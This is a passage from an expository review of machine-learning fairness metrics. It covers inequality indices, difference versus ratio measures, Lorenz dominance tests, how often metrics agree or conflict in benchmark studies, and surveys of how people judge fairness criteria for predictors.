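The index depends only on proportions, so benefits of 1, 2 and 3 are equivalent to 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Adding the constant is therefore equivalent to giving a wrongly refused person half the benefit of a correct prediction instead of none. As the constant grows, the proportional differences shrink and the ranking approaches a ranking by variance, whatever the value of α. The variance is 0.21 for P and 0.09 for N, so P ends up ranked as less fair. Variance also weights the two kinds of error equally, so the size of the constant affects how much more heavily the index counts a wrongful refusal than a wrongful acceptance.

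A benefit of zero causes a further problem when α is zero or negative. At α = 0, the formula takes the logarithm of each person's benefit, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. When α is negative, the formula raises each benefit to a negative power, which for a benefit of zero means dividing by zero. In both cases, one wrongful refusal makes the score infinite. The index could not rank N against a predictor that wrongly refused nine people out of ten, because both would have infinite scores.

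Jin and colleagues avoid this by giving correct predictions a benefit of c, wrongful acceptances c + a and wrongful refusals c − a, and by requiring c − a to be at least 1. The index is then finite for every α they allow, including zero. But someone still has to choose the ratio of a to c, which affects the ranking because the index is scale invariant. With c = 2 and a = 1, P and N both score 0.018 at α = 0, so a slightly different ratio could make one of them look fairer.

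### Different benefits for the same two predictors

The choice of criterion makes an even larger difference. The table below gives the between-group part of the index, with α = 2, for C1 and C2, the two predictors in Speicher and colleagues' ten-person example. It uses every row of their benefit table.

| Criterion behind the benefits | C1 | C2 | Fairer between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 0 | 0.100 | C1 |
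| Equal false positive rates | 0.148 | 0.333 | C1 |
| Equal false negative rates | 0.148 | 0.333 | C1 |
| Equivalent of predictive parity for refusals | 0.056 | 0.333 | C1 |
| Equal accuracy | 0.125 | 0.125 | Tie |
| Predictive parity | 0.333 | 0.333 | Tie |
| Individual fairness | 0.025 | 0 | C2 |

C1 and C2 tie exactly on accuracy, though their results by group are quite different. C1 is correct for 100 percent of the red group, 25 percent of the green and 75 percent of the blue, while C2 is correct for none of the red group and half of each of the others.

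These are seven different questions, so different answers don't contradict each other, and an auditor who cares about who gets a loan should use only the demographic parity row. But then people who care about different criteria cannot use the index to settle their dispute. This defense of the index also doesn't help with P and N, where the criterion stays the same and only the numbers change.

### Group size and the direction of the benefit

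Speicher and colleagues illustrate the effect of group size with two groups that make up 70 and 30 percent of the population. When a correct negative prediction counts as the benefit, the predictor with the higher false positive rate in the larger group scores 0.06, and the predictor with the rates reversed scores 0.04.

For a loan applicant, however, a false positive is the favorable outcome. If it counts as the benefit, the group averages are 0.8 and 0.6, and the scores become 0.008 and 0.010. The ranking reverses although the predictors, the groups and α are the same.

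The variance of the group averages is 0.0084 in all four calculations. Only the average benefit differs, and the index divides by its square. In this pair, the predictor that produces more of what the auditor counts as a benefit therefore gets the better score, and the index adds no penalty for mistreating the larger group.

Group size also affects the between-group part, even when the rates stay fixed. Suppose one group has a false positive rate of 0.8, the rest of the population has a rate of 0.6, and the benefit is a correct negative prediction. The between-group part is 0.056 if the first group is half the population, 0.012 if it is 10 percent and 0.001 if it is 1 percent, although the gap between the rates is always 20 percentage points.

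That suits only an auditor who wants to know the total amount of unequal treatment, since a smaller minority means fewer people are affected. The issue also arises for systems that rank people instead of accepting or refusing them. Kuhlman, Gerych and Rundensteiner (2021), in *Measuring Group Advantage*, prove that, under reasonable assumptions, optimizing one popular ranking metric optimizes the others too. But the metrics differ in how much unfairness they measure, particularly when one group is a large majority.

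### Differences and ratios

An auditor who avoids the inequality index and compares two groups' rates directly still has to choose between their difference and their ratio. Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, asked five teams of researchers why they had used one or the other. All five had used the difference, simply because earlier papers had.

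The paper defines a ratio score as one minus the smaller rate divided by the larger, so zero means equality, as with the difference. Suppose a tool wrongly labels 2 percent of black defendants and 1 percent of white defendants high risk. The difference is only 0.01, but the ratio score is 0.5, because black defendants are twice as likely to be wrongly labeled. A second tool, with rates of 40 and 30 percent, has a difference of 0.10 and a ratio score of 0.25. The first tool is therefore fairer by the difference but less fair by the ratio score.

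The two measures are linked by a short identity:

ratio score = difference / larger rate.

Since a rate is never above 1, the ratio score is never smaller than the difference. Limiting the ratio score to 0.05 therefore also limits the difference to 0.05, but limiting the difference to 0.05 can still leave a much larger ratio score. The choice of measure matters most when errors are rare. It matters little when both rates lie in a narrow range well above zero, because one measure then nearly determines the other.

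Yeh and colleagues checked this by generating 1.5 million logistic regression models with random parameters and applying them to the COMPAS data and to LIAR, a collection of political statements labeled true or false, with the speakers' parties as the groups. The models' accuracy always lay between about 0.3 and 0.7, and the difference in accuracy between groups nearly determined the ratio score. Error rates ranged from 0 to 1, and models with the same difference in error rates could have very different ratio scores. When the researchers removed race or party and closely related inputs, differences in error rates became small without any effort to make the models fair, while ratio scores still ranged from 0 to 1. A model could therefore easily meet a limit on the difference in error rates, and an auditor might learn little from knowing that it had.

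Training models with either measure as a penalty gave nearly the same combinations of difference and ratio. The results diverged with a Seldonian algorithm, a method designed to guarantee with high confidence that a model stays within a fairness limit. On the COMPAS data, models with a limit on the difference in false negative rates had widely varying ratio scores.

Yeh and colleagues recommend the ratio unless the application gives a reason to prefer the difference, in which case they suggest reporting both. Their analysis covers only two groups at a time. They argue mainly that the ratio is stricter. That is a good reason to use it for setting a limit but a weaker reason to use it for ranking predictors, because the ratio depends on whether the auditor counts acceptances or refusals, as the loan example shows.

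| | Current model | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in acceptance or refusal rates | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Ratio score for acceptance rates | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Ratio score for refusal rates | 0.43 | 0.44 |

Model B counts as fairer if the bank divides acceptance rates and slightly less fair if it divides refusal rates, although each set of rates follows from the other. If the bank subtracts the rates instead, the gap is the same size for acceptances and refusals, but a rise from 1 to 2 percent counts the same as a rise from 50 to 51 percent.

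### Lorenz dominance

The best way for an auditor to handle all these reversals is to accept a ranking only if it holds for every reasonable choice, and otherwise to leave the two predictors unranked. Economists have a standard way to do this when the choice is which index to use.

The *Lorenz curve* plots the share of the total benefit that goes to the x% of people with the lowest benefits, for every x from 0 to 100. If everyone has the same benefit, the curve is a straight diagonal, and if benefits are unequal, it falls below the diagonal. One distribution *Lorenz-dominates* another if its curve is nowhere lower and somewhere higher.

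Aaberge and Mogstad (2010), in *Robust Inequality Comparisons*, explain that when one Lorenz curve is above another, transfers from richer to poorer people that leave everyone's rank unchanged can turn the lower curve into the higher one. Every index that satisfies the transfer principle and the other basic conditions (anonymity, population invariance and scale invariance) therefore ranks the distribution with the higher curve as more equal. *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) describes the transfer principle as the only value judgment such a comparison needs. Atkinson showed that if two distributions have the same average, all welfare functions that assign higher welfare to more equal distributions rank them the same way exactly when their Lorenz curves do not cross.

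P and N fail the test.

| People with the lowest benefits | Share of total benefit under P | Share of total benefit under N |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% | 8% | 0% |
| Lowest 30% | 23% | 22% |
| Lowest 50% | 38% | 44% |
| Lowest 70% | 54% | 67% |

The curves cross a little above 30 percent, so an auditor using this test would not rank P and N. That seems right, given how easily their order changes. The curves also cross in the group-size example of Speicher and colleagues, whichever outcome counts as the benefit.

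C1 and C2 pass this test because, with individual benefits of 0, 1 and 2, C1's Lorenz curve is never below C2's. The lowest 30 percent of people, for example, have 10 percent of the total benefit under C1 and none under C2. C1 is therefore fairer overall for every α at which the index is finite. It still dominates C2 if a wrongful acceptance is worth any amount from 1 to 2, so this ranking does not depend on the exact numbers that Speicher and colleagues chose. Model B also dominates the bank's current model, but only narrowly.

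Aaberge and Mogstad also describe weaker tests for curves that cross. One adds up the area under each curve starting from the bottom, which gives more weight to inequality among people with little, and another starts from the top. The test that starts from the top ranks N as more equal than P, but the one that starts from the bottom still doesn't rank them. The Gini coefficient, which weights neither end more heavily, is 0.16 for P and 0.10 for N. So an auditor who decides which end matters more gets a ranking from these tests only by choosing the top.

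### How many pairs remain unranked

Lorenz curves often cross in practice, according to Aaberge and Mogstad, which is why most studies of income rely on one or two indices instead. The Lorenz curves of predictions can cross too. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) constructs two distributions with the same average that the Gini coefficient and the variance rank in opposite orders, and shows that their Lorenz curves must cross.

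If five of ten people deserve acceptance, a predictor can make between zero and five errors of each kind, which gives 36 combinations and 630 pairs to compare. With benefits of 0, 1 and 2, the Lorenz curves cross in 166 of these pairs, or 26 percent. This percentage is only a rough guide, because the count gives every combination equal weight and real predictors would not produce them all equally often.

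Surprisingly, two predictors are unranked if one wrongly accepts one person, the other wrongly accepts two, and neither makes any other error. Their curves cross because the predictor with two errors has more people at the top, but each of them has a smaller share of a larger total. The curves cannot cross when both predictors have the same average benefit, because the one with fewer errors then dominates.

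An auditor who also cares about how much benefit people get can use the *generalized Lorenz curve*, which plots the running total of benefit instead of its share. *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance* (2021) uses these curves to compare rankings in recommender systems, where a ranking affects both users and the people who supply the items. It counts a ranking as fair if no other ranking dominates it for both sides taken together.

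The generalized test leaves 85 of the 630 pairs unranked, or 13 percent. That is close to the share found for incomes. Moore's *Ranking income distributions using the geometric mean and a related general measure* reports that the test left about 16 to 18 percent of pairs unranked in two international data sets.

A stricter version, *rank dominance*, compares the person with the lowest benefit under each predictor, then the next lowest, and so on. It requires only agreement that a wrongful refusal is the worst result and a wrongful acceptance the best, not the specific values 0, 1 and 2. It leaves 225 of the 630 pairs (36 percent) unranked, while Moore's figures for incomes imply 22 to 25 percent. Jenkins (2021), in *Inequality Comparisons with Ordinal Data*, develops a related test of inequality for outcomes that have an order but no agreed values. It ranked a substantial number of pairs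 when applied to surveys of life satisfaction in six countries.

P beats N by both the generalized test and rank dominance, because P gives at least as much benefit at every position in the line. This result depends on the assumption that a wrongful acceptance is a gain, and under that assumption lending to everyone also beats a perfect predictor by the same two tests.

The ordinary Lorenz test ranks the perfect predictor first, but it still ranks lending to everyone above the bank's current model, so every index that satisfies the four conditions gives the same ranking, whatever its α. By testing for dominance, an auditor can avoid choosing an index arbitrarily, and sometimes avoid specifying exact benefit values, but must still decide what counts as a benefit and whose benefits to include.

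## Whether fairness metrics rank predictors alike in practice

If most metrics ranked predictors the same way, an auditor's choice of metric would matter little. In 2019, Sorelle Friedler and colleagues compared methods for reducing bias on several data sets and found that many fairness measures were strongly correlated. They also found that a method's results depended on how they split the data into training and test sets.

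Researchers often report very few metrics. In a survey of papers on reducing bias, 45 percent used only one fairness metric. Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Enough*, found that 13 of 60 papers used more than five. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) found that most of the metrics in use concern groups, and that researchers use individual fairness metrics inconsistently. If metrics disagree, a method can look successful only because of which metric its designers reported.

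### Which metrics move together

Majumder and colleagues took 30 metrics from the AIF360 toolkit, 26 that measure a model's predictions and four that measure the data. They used seven data sets, covering income, reoffending, credit, heart disease, bank marketing, school grades and survival on the Titanic. They trained three models on each data set: an ordinary logistic regression and two designed to be fairer. One of the fairer models used reweighing, which gives training examples different weights depending on group and label. The other, Meta Fair Classifier, builds a fairness penalty into training.

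They repeated this on 25 splits of each data set, calculated how strongly each pair of metrics correlated, and grouped similar metrics. The 26 prediction metrics formed seven clusters.

| Metrics in the cluster | Number |
|---|---|
| Gaps in acceptance rates, true positive rates, false positive rates and false negative rates | 8 |
| Between-group versions of the inequality indices | 6 |
| Gaps in overall error rates and in the share of refused people with a positive outcome | 4 |
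| Generalized entropy index, Theil index and coefficient of variation | 3 |
| Gaps in predictive value (PPV) | 2 |
| Average size of the gaps in true and false positive rates, and a measure of how much a model amplifies bias in the data | 2 |
| Overall acceptance rate | 1 |

Demographic parity and equalized odds therefore mostly moved together, while predictive parity moved separately. Majumder and colleagues recommend deciding which kinds of fairness are relevant, then testing one metric from the cluster for each kind.

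Some of the agreement follows from how the metrics are defined. The difference in true positive rates is the difference in false negative rates with the sign reversed. AIF360's coefficient of variation is twice the square root of the generalized entropy index, so the two always rank predictors identically. The clustering method also ignores the direction of a correlation, so two metrics can share a cluster even if one rises whenever the other falls.

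*Finding Representative Group Fairness Metrics Using Correlation Estimations* (2021) examines whether fairness metrics move in the same direction, using about 1,000 sample models. Reducing unfairness on one metric also reduced it on closely correlated metrics and increased it on negatively correlated ones. But the paper's example of a negative correlation is between equal opportunity and the difference in false negative rates, which may be the same gap with opposite signs.

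A predictor can be fair by one metric and unfair by another even when the two metrics rank predictors identically. Majumder and colleagues counted a model as fair if a metric was within 0.1 of an ideal value of zero, or between 0.8 and 1.2 if the ideal was one. By this rule, the logistic regression was unfair on 23 percent of the metrics for the school data and on 77 percent for the Titanic data. On five of the seven data sets, it was fair by the generalized entropy index and unfair by the coefficient of variation. A coefficient of 0.1 corresponds to an index of only 0.0025, so the same cutoff is far stricter for the coefficient.

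### Why the inequality indices barely changed

Majumder and colleagues also looked for metrics that hardly responded to changes in the data or the model. They found two clusters of these, the inequality indices and their between-group versions, and concluded that a fairness analysis can leave both out. The table gives median results for the COMPAS data, ignoring the direction of each gap.

| | Logistic regression | Reweighing | Meta Fair Classifier |
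|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in acceptance rates | 0.264 | 0.049 | 0.205 |
| Average gap in true and false positive rates | 0.252 | 0.029 | 0.181 |
| Gap in PPV | 0.040 | 0.138 | 0.037 |
| Generalized entropy index | 0.193 | 0.189 | 0.192 |
| Theil index | 0.268 | 0.263 | 0.269 |
| Between-group generalized entropy | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Reweighing cut the gap in acceptance rates by 81 percent but the generalized entropy index by only 2 percent. This is expected from the index's formula, because moving errors from one group to another leaves the total unchanged. An auditor concerned with group differences would learn little from the total, though it still measures what Speicher and colleagues intended.

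The case against the between-group versions is weaker, because Majumder and colleagues judged sensitivity by the absolute spread of a metric's values, which makes any metric with small values look insensitive. For the logistic regression, the between-group index had a spread of 0.002, as large as its median.

The values of the between-group generalized entropy index are small because the index squares the gap in average benefits between groups. For two groups of equal size, an overall average benefit of 1 and α = 2, the index is the squared gap divided by 8. A gap of 0.2 gives 0.005, and the index reaches the cutoff of 0.1 only when the gap is about 0.89. Its values therefore unsurprisingly fell in the "fair" range on all seven data sets.

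The table also shows that reweighing greatly improved demographic parity and equalized odds but more than tripled the gap in PPV. On all seven data sets, each of the two fairness methods moved at least five of the 26 metrics further from their ideal values.

### How often metrics conflict

Even when two fairness metrics are correlated, the fairest predictor by one may not be the fairest by the other. Jones, Hickey and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics and methods for a systematic comparison of fairness-aware machine learning algorithms*, compared seven standard learning algorithms without any fairness constraint. They measured fairness by equal opportunity and by the ratio of the groups' acceptance rates. The same algorithm was fairest by both metrics on all four synthetic data sets but in only two of four comparisons on real data. Two unrelated metrics would agree about one time in seven, so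 these agreed well above that rate, though there were only eight comparisons.

The metrics differed more in whether they rated a model as fair than in how they ranked the models. Most of the ordinary models scored about 0.9 or higher on equal opportunity, where 1 is perfect, but nearly all had an acceptance ratio below 0.8, a common warning level for discrimination.

Ji, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Causality-Aided Trade-off Analysis for Machine Learning Fairness*, estimated how often a method improves one metric while worsening another. They applied 12 methods to neural networks trained on the Adult, COMPAS and German credit data, with two protected attributes for each data set. In each of the six combinations of data set and attribute, between two and five methods had opposite effects on the Theil index and the average odds difference, which combines the gaps in true and false positive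 rates.

Even two ways of comparing acceptance rates conflicted. On the Adult data, with sex as the protected attribute, eight methods traded off accuracy against the difference in acceptance rates, but only one traded off accuracy against their ratio. At least seven methods must therefore have improved the difference and worsened the ratio, or the reverse. This can happen when a method lowers both rates. If acceptance rates fall from 30 and 10 percent to 15 and 4 percent, the difference shrinks from 20 to 11 percentage points, but the ratio of the lower rate to the higher one falls from 0.33 to 0.27.

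The choice of protected attribute matters too. When the 12 methods targeted race on the COMPAS data, seven improved the average odds difference for one attribute (race or sex) and worsened it for the other.

Ji and colleagues also estimated which metrics cause these trade-offs and the ones between fairness and accuracy. They counted a metric as a cause if the estimated effect of changing it helped explain why two metrics moved in opposite directions. The Theil index was a cause 42 times, the average odds difference 30 times and the difference in acceptance rates 13 times. These counts do not measure how often each metric conflicts with another.

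The estimates come from causal diagrams that an algorithm learned from the data, one for each of six settings. The diagrams have 138 links on average, but only 14 appear in all six, so the causal counts are weaker evidence than the trade-offs.

Ji and colleagues recommend the Theil index as the most informative measure of individual fairness, but Majumder and colleagues would leave it out. Both positions make sense because the index tracks changes in errors that also affect accuracy but misses differences between groups.

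*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* reports strong disagreement in tests of two face recognition models, but this may be an artifact of how the groups were ranked. The paper groups people by the first letter of their names. In its table of four groups, accuracy falls and both error rates rise from the first group to the last, so all three metrics give the same order from best served to worst. If the groups are ranked from highest to lowest value on each metric, the paper's disagreement index is still about 0.9 for this table. Replacing accuracy with the overall error rate lowers it to 0.02. The paper reports values between 0.99 and 1.14 at other cutoffs.

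### Judging a fairness method by different criteria

How effective a bias-reduction method looks can also depend on the fairness criterion. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested ThresholdOptimizer, a tool that sets group cutoffs for a trained model to meet a chosen criterion. The eight evaluations drew on seven data sources and applied the tool to logistic regression, gradient boosting and, in five evaluations, random forests. The table shows the gap before and after the tool targeted each criterion.

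| Data and model | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| School grades, gradient boosting | 0.237 → 0.215 | 0.314 → 0.114 |
| School grades, random forest | 0.235 → 0.363 | 0.263 → 0.180 |
| Health care, logistic regression | 0.069 → 0.013 | 0.034 → 0.030 |

The same tool can look like a success or a failure depending on which fairness metric is reported. For gradient boosting on the school data, it cut the equalized odds gap by 64 percent but the demographic parity gap by only 9 percent. For logistic regression on the health care data, it cut the equalized odds gap by 12 percent and the demographic parity gap by 81 percent.

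The two columns come from separate adjustments, so they do not show that two metrics give conflicting results for a single predictor. The percentages also exaggerate some contrasts. The health care model's equalized odds gap was small to begin with, and the school data cover only 395 students.

Narla also warns against relying on a ratio alone. In data from the lender Lending Club, the original gradient boosting model predicted default 2.78 times as often for borrowers in the lowest income quarter as for those in the highest. The adjustment brought this ratio to 0.97, close to parity, but it also raised the share of borrowers predicted to default from under 4 percent to about 40 percent in every income quarter. Only 20 percent of borrowers actually defaulted.

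Part of this rise may come from how the tool chose its cutoffs rather than from the fairness constraint. The original model used an ordinary cutoff, while the tool chose cutoffs to maximize balanced accuracy, which gives defaulters and non-defaulters equal weight. Narla did not test a model that maximized balanced accuracy without a fairness constraint, so the results do not separate the two effects.

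On farm loans, the ratio between partnerships and corporations moved closer to 1, from 0.65 to 1.04, while the largest gap among all types of business grew from 0.009 to 0.031. This was possible because the ratio covered only two types of business.

### Small groups, random splits and training settings

A few people can reverse a result when a metric measures only the gap between the highest and lowest group rates. When Narla included every racial group in the COMPAS data, the demographic parity constraint appeared to widen the gap for logistic regression from 0.545 to 0.714. When Narla excluded groups of fewer than 30 people, the constraint narrowed the gap from 0.385 to 0.187. The excluded groups contained only eight of the 1,235 defendants in the test data.

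The data used to choose the cutoffs mattered too. For the random forest on the school data, Narla first chose the cutoffs on the records used to train the model, and the gap rose to 0.363. With cutoffs chosen on separate records, it fell to 0.007.

Inconsistent experiments make published results hard to compare. Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) note in *FFB* that earlier papers' reported accuracy on the Adult data differed by as much as 17 percentage points. They ran 45,079 experiments with a benchmark that prepares the data the same way for every method. ABCFair, another benchmark, lets users specify the problem, including the fairness criterion and the protected attributes, before comparing methods.

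Even with standard preparation, results vary randomly between runs. Han and colleagues trained an ordinary model on the German credit data ten times, with different splits and random seeds. Accuracy averaged 75.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points. The equalized odds score, with gender as the protected attribute, averaged 14.5 points, with a standard deviation of 11.6. On data like these, a 10-point difference between two methods in a single run could easily be due to chance.

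The benchmark also shows differences between metrics that remain after accounting for this variation. On US census data about employment, the ordinary model's acceptance rates for men and women differed by only 0.6 percentage points, but its equalized odds score was 10.8 points. With race as the protected attribute, the figures were 1.4 and 3.5 points. The disparity is therefore larger for race under demographic parity but larger for gender under equalized odds.

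Han and colleagues concluded that HSIC, which penalizes statistical dependence between predictions and group membership, gave the best overall trade-off between fairness and performance. Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Different Horses for Different Courses*, checked this result using the benchmark's code. They compared seven methods on seven data sets under seven combinations of training settings, varying the network's size, learning rate and number of examples processed at a time.

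No method consistently performed best. On the Adult data, HSIC did best under the benchmark's original settings, but two other methods matched or beat it under different settings. With large batches and a high learning rate, most of the methods that usually did best failed to train properly, and two otherwise mediocre methods had good fairness scores. When Ganesh and colleagues kept only each method's best results across all settings, several methods were competitive on almost every data set. A benchmark with one fixed setting may therefore favor whichever method suits that setting. The study covered only methods that act during training, so it leaves out approaches such as separate group cutoffs and unprocessing.

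Models with similar scores can also treat individuals differently. Among ordinary models with similar accuracy on the COMPAS data, 93 percent of people received different predictions from different models. Most methods for reducing bias increased this share on most data sets.

The cutoff can also change which method ranks first. Jones and colleagues looked for the most accurate method with an acceptance ratio above 0.8, first with a fixed cutoff of 0.5 and then with a cutoff that accepted about 20 percent of people. The same method ranked first under both cutoffs in only one of eight comparisons. They reported the most accurate run for each top-ranked method, so chance may explain some of the changes.

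Rankings can depend even on how a single metric is estimated. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement* (2025) compares several methods of estimating the same fairness metric for models that predict a number instead of a label. Two of the methods ranked cases similarly on one range of synthetic data, with a Kendall's tau of 0.82, but their rankings were almost unrelated on another range, with a tau of 0.02.

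### When to expect agreement

The arithmetic of the confusion table explains much of this pattern. For two groups, let p be the average of their base rates. A predictor's signal is again its true positive rate minus its false positive rate. If every gap is the first group's rate minus the second's, then

gap in acceptance rates = p × gap in true positive rates + (1 − p) × gap in false positive rates + gap in base rates × average signal.

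For the current model in the loan example, the three terms are 0.175, 0.083 and 0.042, which add up to 0.30. Most of the acceptance gap comes from unequal error rates, so reducing the error-rate gaps would also bring the model closer to demographic parity. When base rates are similar and both error-rate gaps favor the same group, demographic parity and equalized odds will usually rank models the same way if the differences between the models are large.

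The metrics can disagree when contributions to the acceptance gap cancel out. In the employment example, nearly all of the equalized odds violation comes from false positives, which by themselves would create an acceptance gap of about 5 percentage points. A difference in base rates offsets most of that, so the actual gap is 0.6 points.

Agreement is strongest when the groups have the same base rate and every model accepts the same share of each group. Let p now be that base rate and A the acceptance rate. Ignoring direction,

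gap in false positive rates = p/(1 − p) × gap in true positive rates,

gap in PPV = p/A × gap in true positive rates,

gap in accuracy = 2p × gap in true positive rates.

With a base rate of 0.4 and an acceptance rate of 0.5, a gap of 0.10 in true positive rates means gaps of 0.067 in false positive rates and 0.08 in both PPV and accuracy. All four metrics rank the models identically, because each gap is a fixed multiple of the others. Demographic parity cannot distinguish the models, since they all meet it. The between-group inequality index with individual benefits cannot distinguish them either, because a group's average benefit is 1 plus its acceptance rate minus its base rate.

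These fixed multiples don't hold if the models accept different shares of people. When base rates also differ, predictive parity is the criterion most likely to conflict with the other two, because equal error rates then usually produce unequal predictive values. The COMPAS results are consistent with this, since reweighing nearly equalized acceptance and error rates but widened the PPV gap from 0.040 to 0.138.

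## Whether an application settles the choice: surveys and law

Fairness metrics often rank the same predictors differently, so someone has to choose a metric. People who would rank predictors only within a specific application expect the application to guide that choice. In lending or hiring, the guidance could come from the people affected or from the law.

### Which criterion matches people's judgments

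Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, tested which fairness criterion best matches people's choices between two predictors. They recruited 100 online workers for a scenario about predicting crime and 100 for one about predicting skin cancer. Each question showed ten invented people with their race, gender and true label, and the labels that two equally accurate algorithms gave them. Participants said which algorithm was more discriminatory.

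A program chose each question based on the earlier answers, so that it would usually need no more than 20 to identify which of four criteria a participant was following. It relied on the assumption that a supporter of a criterion is more likely to object to the algorithm whose results are more unequal across groups. Following Speicher and colleagues, it measured this inequality using the generalized entropy index, with α = 2.

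| Best-matching criterion | Crime | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 80% | 73% |
| Equal accuracy | 0% | 3% |
| Equal false negative rates | 4% | 0% |
| Predictive parity | 2% | 0% |
| No clear match | 14% | 24% |

Demographic parity came first in both the crime and cancer scenarios, with no significant differences by gender, race, age, education or politics. The researchers had expected most people to want equal error rates in the crime scenario and equal accuracy in the cancer scenario.

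Demographic parity is also the easiest of the four criteria to check, because a participant can count the predictions and ignore the true labels. To test whether this explained the result, the researchers showed 20 people per scenario the calculated disparity under every criterion. Demographic parity still matched 17 of the 20 in the crime scenario, but only 9 in the cancer scenario. The researchers counted both results as majorities, although 9 of 20 is less than half.

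A study with longer sessions produced almost the opposite result. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) met individually with 26 people without AI expertise and explained eight metrics to them. Participants then decided how to judge a credit-rating model, and none chose demographic parity. Their most common choice was *counterfactual fairness*, which in this study meant that a prediction should stay the same if one fact about the applicant changes and everything else does not. The next most common was a metric they designed themselves, usually by combining existing ones.

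Twenty of the 26 also used different metrics for different features, such as one for gender and another for the number of dependents. As they worked, ten changed their minds about which features mattered most. The two studies differ in their subject, sample and method, so it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) notes that most such research limits people to existing metrics, although recent studies find that people want custom ones.

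Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, found support for treating people according to merit. They asked 200 US online workers to rate three ways a loan officer could divide $50,000 between two applicants with different repayment rates: giving it all to the applicant with the higher rate, splitting it equally, and splitting it in proportion to the rates. With rates of 70 and 40 percent, the proportional split is about $31,800 and $18,200.

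Participants rated the proportional split fairer than the equal one for all four pairs of repayment rates. They also rated it fairer than giving everything to one applicant, except when the rates were very far apart. A second study, with 1,800 people, included the applicants' race, and participants again rated the proportional split fairest overall. But when the rates were far apart, they considered giving everything to the applicant with the higher rate fairer than an equal split only if that applicant was black. These results are weak evidence about predictors, because a yes-or-no predictor cannot give each applicant part of a loan.

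### How answers vary

Information about the cause of a disparity can change how people judge it. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people, most of them with technical training, about a system that detects cancer in patients of two races. Participants preferred equal accuracy for both races when they were told nothing about separate models for each race, or were told that such models were equally accurate. When they were told that the separate models differed in accuracy by ten percentage points, they gave the highest average rating to a system that kept the difference.

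In one question, a system could be 88 percent accurate for both races, or 88 percent for one and 78 percent for the other. The second system is no more accurate for either race, yet participants tended to rate systems like it as fairer. The difference was often only marginally significant. Tong and colleagues suggest that people used the separate models as a reference point. The preference was weaker when the race with higher accuracy also had more training data, perhaps because participants then blamed the gap on data collection.

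Srivastava and colleagues also asked people to choose between accuracy and equality. One algorithm was 89 percent accurate for women and 99 percent for men, while another was 86 percent accurate for both. The second is a case of levelling down, since it is less accurate for women as well as men. Participants put more weight on accuracy when the predictions affected life expectancy or jail time than when they concerned flu symptoms or bail.

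In a larger study, *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 777 people in the US about four uses of automated decisions. The share who put accuracy before fairness was 68 percent for hiring, 75 percent for mortgages, 78 percent for medical insurance and 80 percent for prison sentences, but these differences were not statistically significant. The application mattered more when fairness competed with privacy. In hiring, 76 percent put fairness ahead of hiding whose sensitive data had trained the system, compared with 40 percent for mortgages.

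The accuracy question was extreme, however, because participants had to accept "highly incorrect" results to completely remove a bias in favor of brunettes. Their answers don't show how much accuracy they would give up to close a more typical gap between groups. Many participants also regarded inaccurate decisions as unfair in themselves, so they may not have seen the question as a choice between fairness and accuracy.

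Answers can also depend on who is asked. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,193 US residents, half about hiring and half about bail. Participants of all political views and identities liked algorithms that treated similar people alike regardless of group, and disliked ones that favored historically privileged groups. They disagreed about algorithms that favored historically marginalized groups. For hiring, liberals trusted and supported these algorithms more than conservatives did. For bail, participants who were not white rated them higher than white participants did. Telling people about past injustice in hiring or bail had no significant effect on their views.

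Even a unanimous survey would not prove that a criterion is right. *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) objects that this research implicitly treats people as good judges of what is fair. A majority might approve of a rule that mistreats a minority. Surveys are more reliable for measuring how much an error hurts, because the people affected often know best. Loan applicants, for example, know better than a bank what a refusal would do to them.

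### Recovering weights from comparisons

Few people can say how many times worse one error is than another. *Metric elicitation* avoids this question by asking them to choose between pairs of predictors and working out the weights that explain their choices. Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, extended the method to fairness. They assume that a person prefers the predictor with the lower value of

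cost = (1 − λ) × weighted error rates + λ × weighted gaps between groups,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the gaps count. The procedure has three steps:

1. Find the error weights by showing pairs of predictors that each have the same error rates in every group. The gaps are then zero, so only the error weights affect the choice.
2. Find the gap weights by showing predictors that accept everyone in one group, or refuse everyone in it, and differ only in how they treat the other group. This fixes the direction of every gap, and the procedure can subtract the cost of the errors, which it knows from step 1.
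3. Find λ by varying the predictions for one group while the other groups get random predictions.

Each step narrows down the answer by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. For step 1, let w be the weight on the false negative rate (FNR) and 1 − w the weight on the false positive rate (FPR). The person first chooses between a predictor with an FNR of 0.2 and an FPR of 0.4, and one with these rates swapped. If they choose the first, w is above 0.5, and the next choice could be between an FNR of 0.2 with an FPR of 0.5, and an FNR of 0.3 with an FPR of 0.2. These two have the same weighted error when w is 0.75, so the choice shows whether w is between 0.5 and 0.75 or above 0.75.

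The number of questions grows only in proportion to the number of weights but can still be too many for a person to answer. With two labels and two groups, a person would have to make several hundred comparisons to reach the precision Hiranandani and colleagues used in their experiments. They tested the procedure on simulated people whose answers followed the formula. The recovered weights ranked 100 classifiers almost exactly as the true weights did on each of four data sets, and did better than standard metrics. This shows that the procedure works if the formula describes how people judge predictors, but the experiments did not test that assumption.

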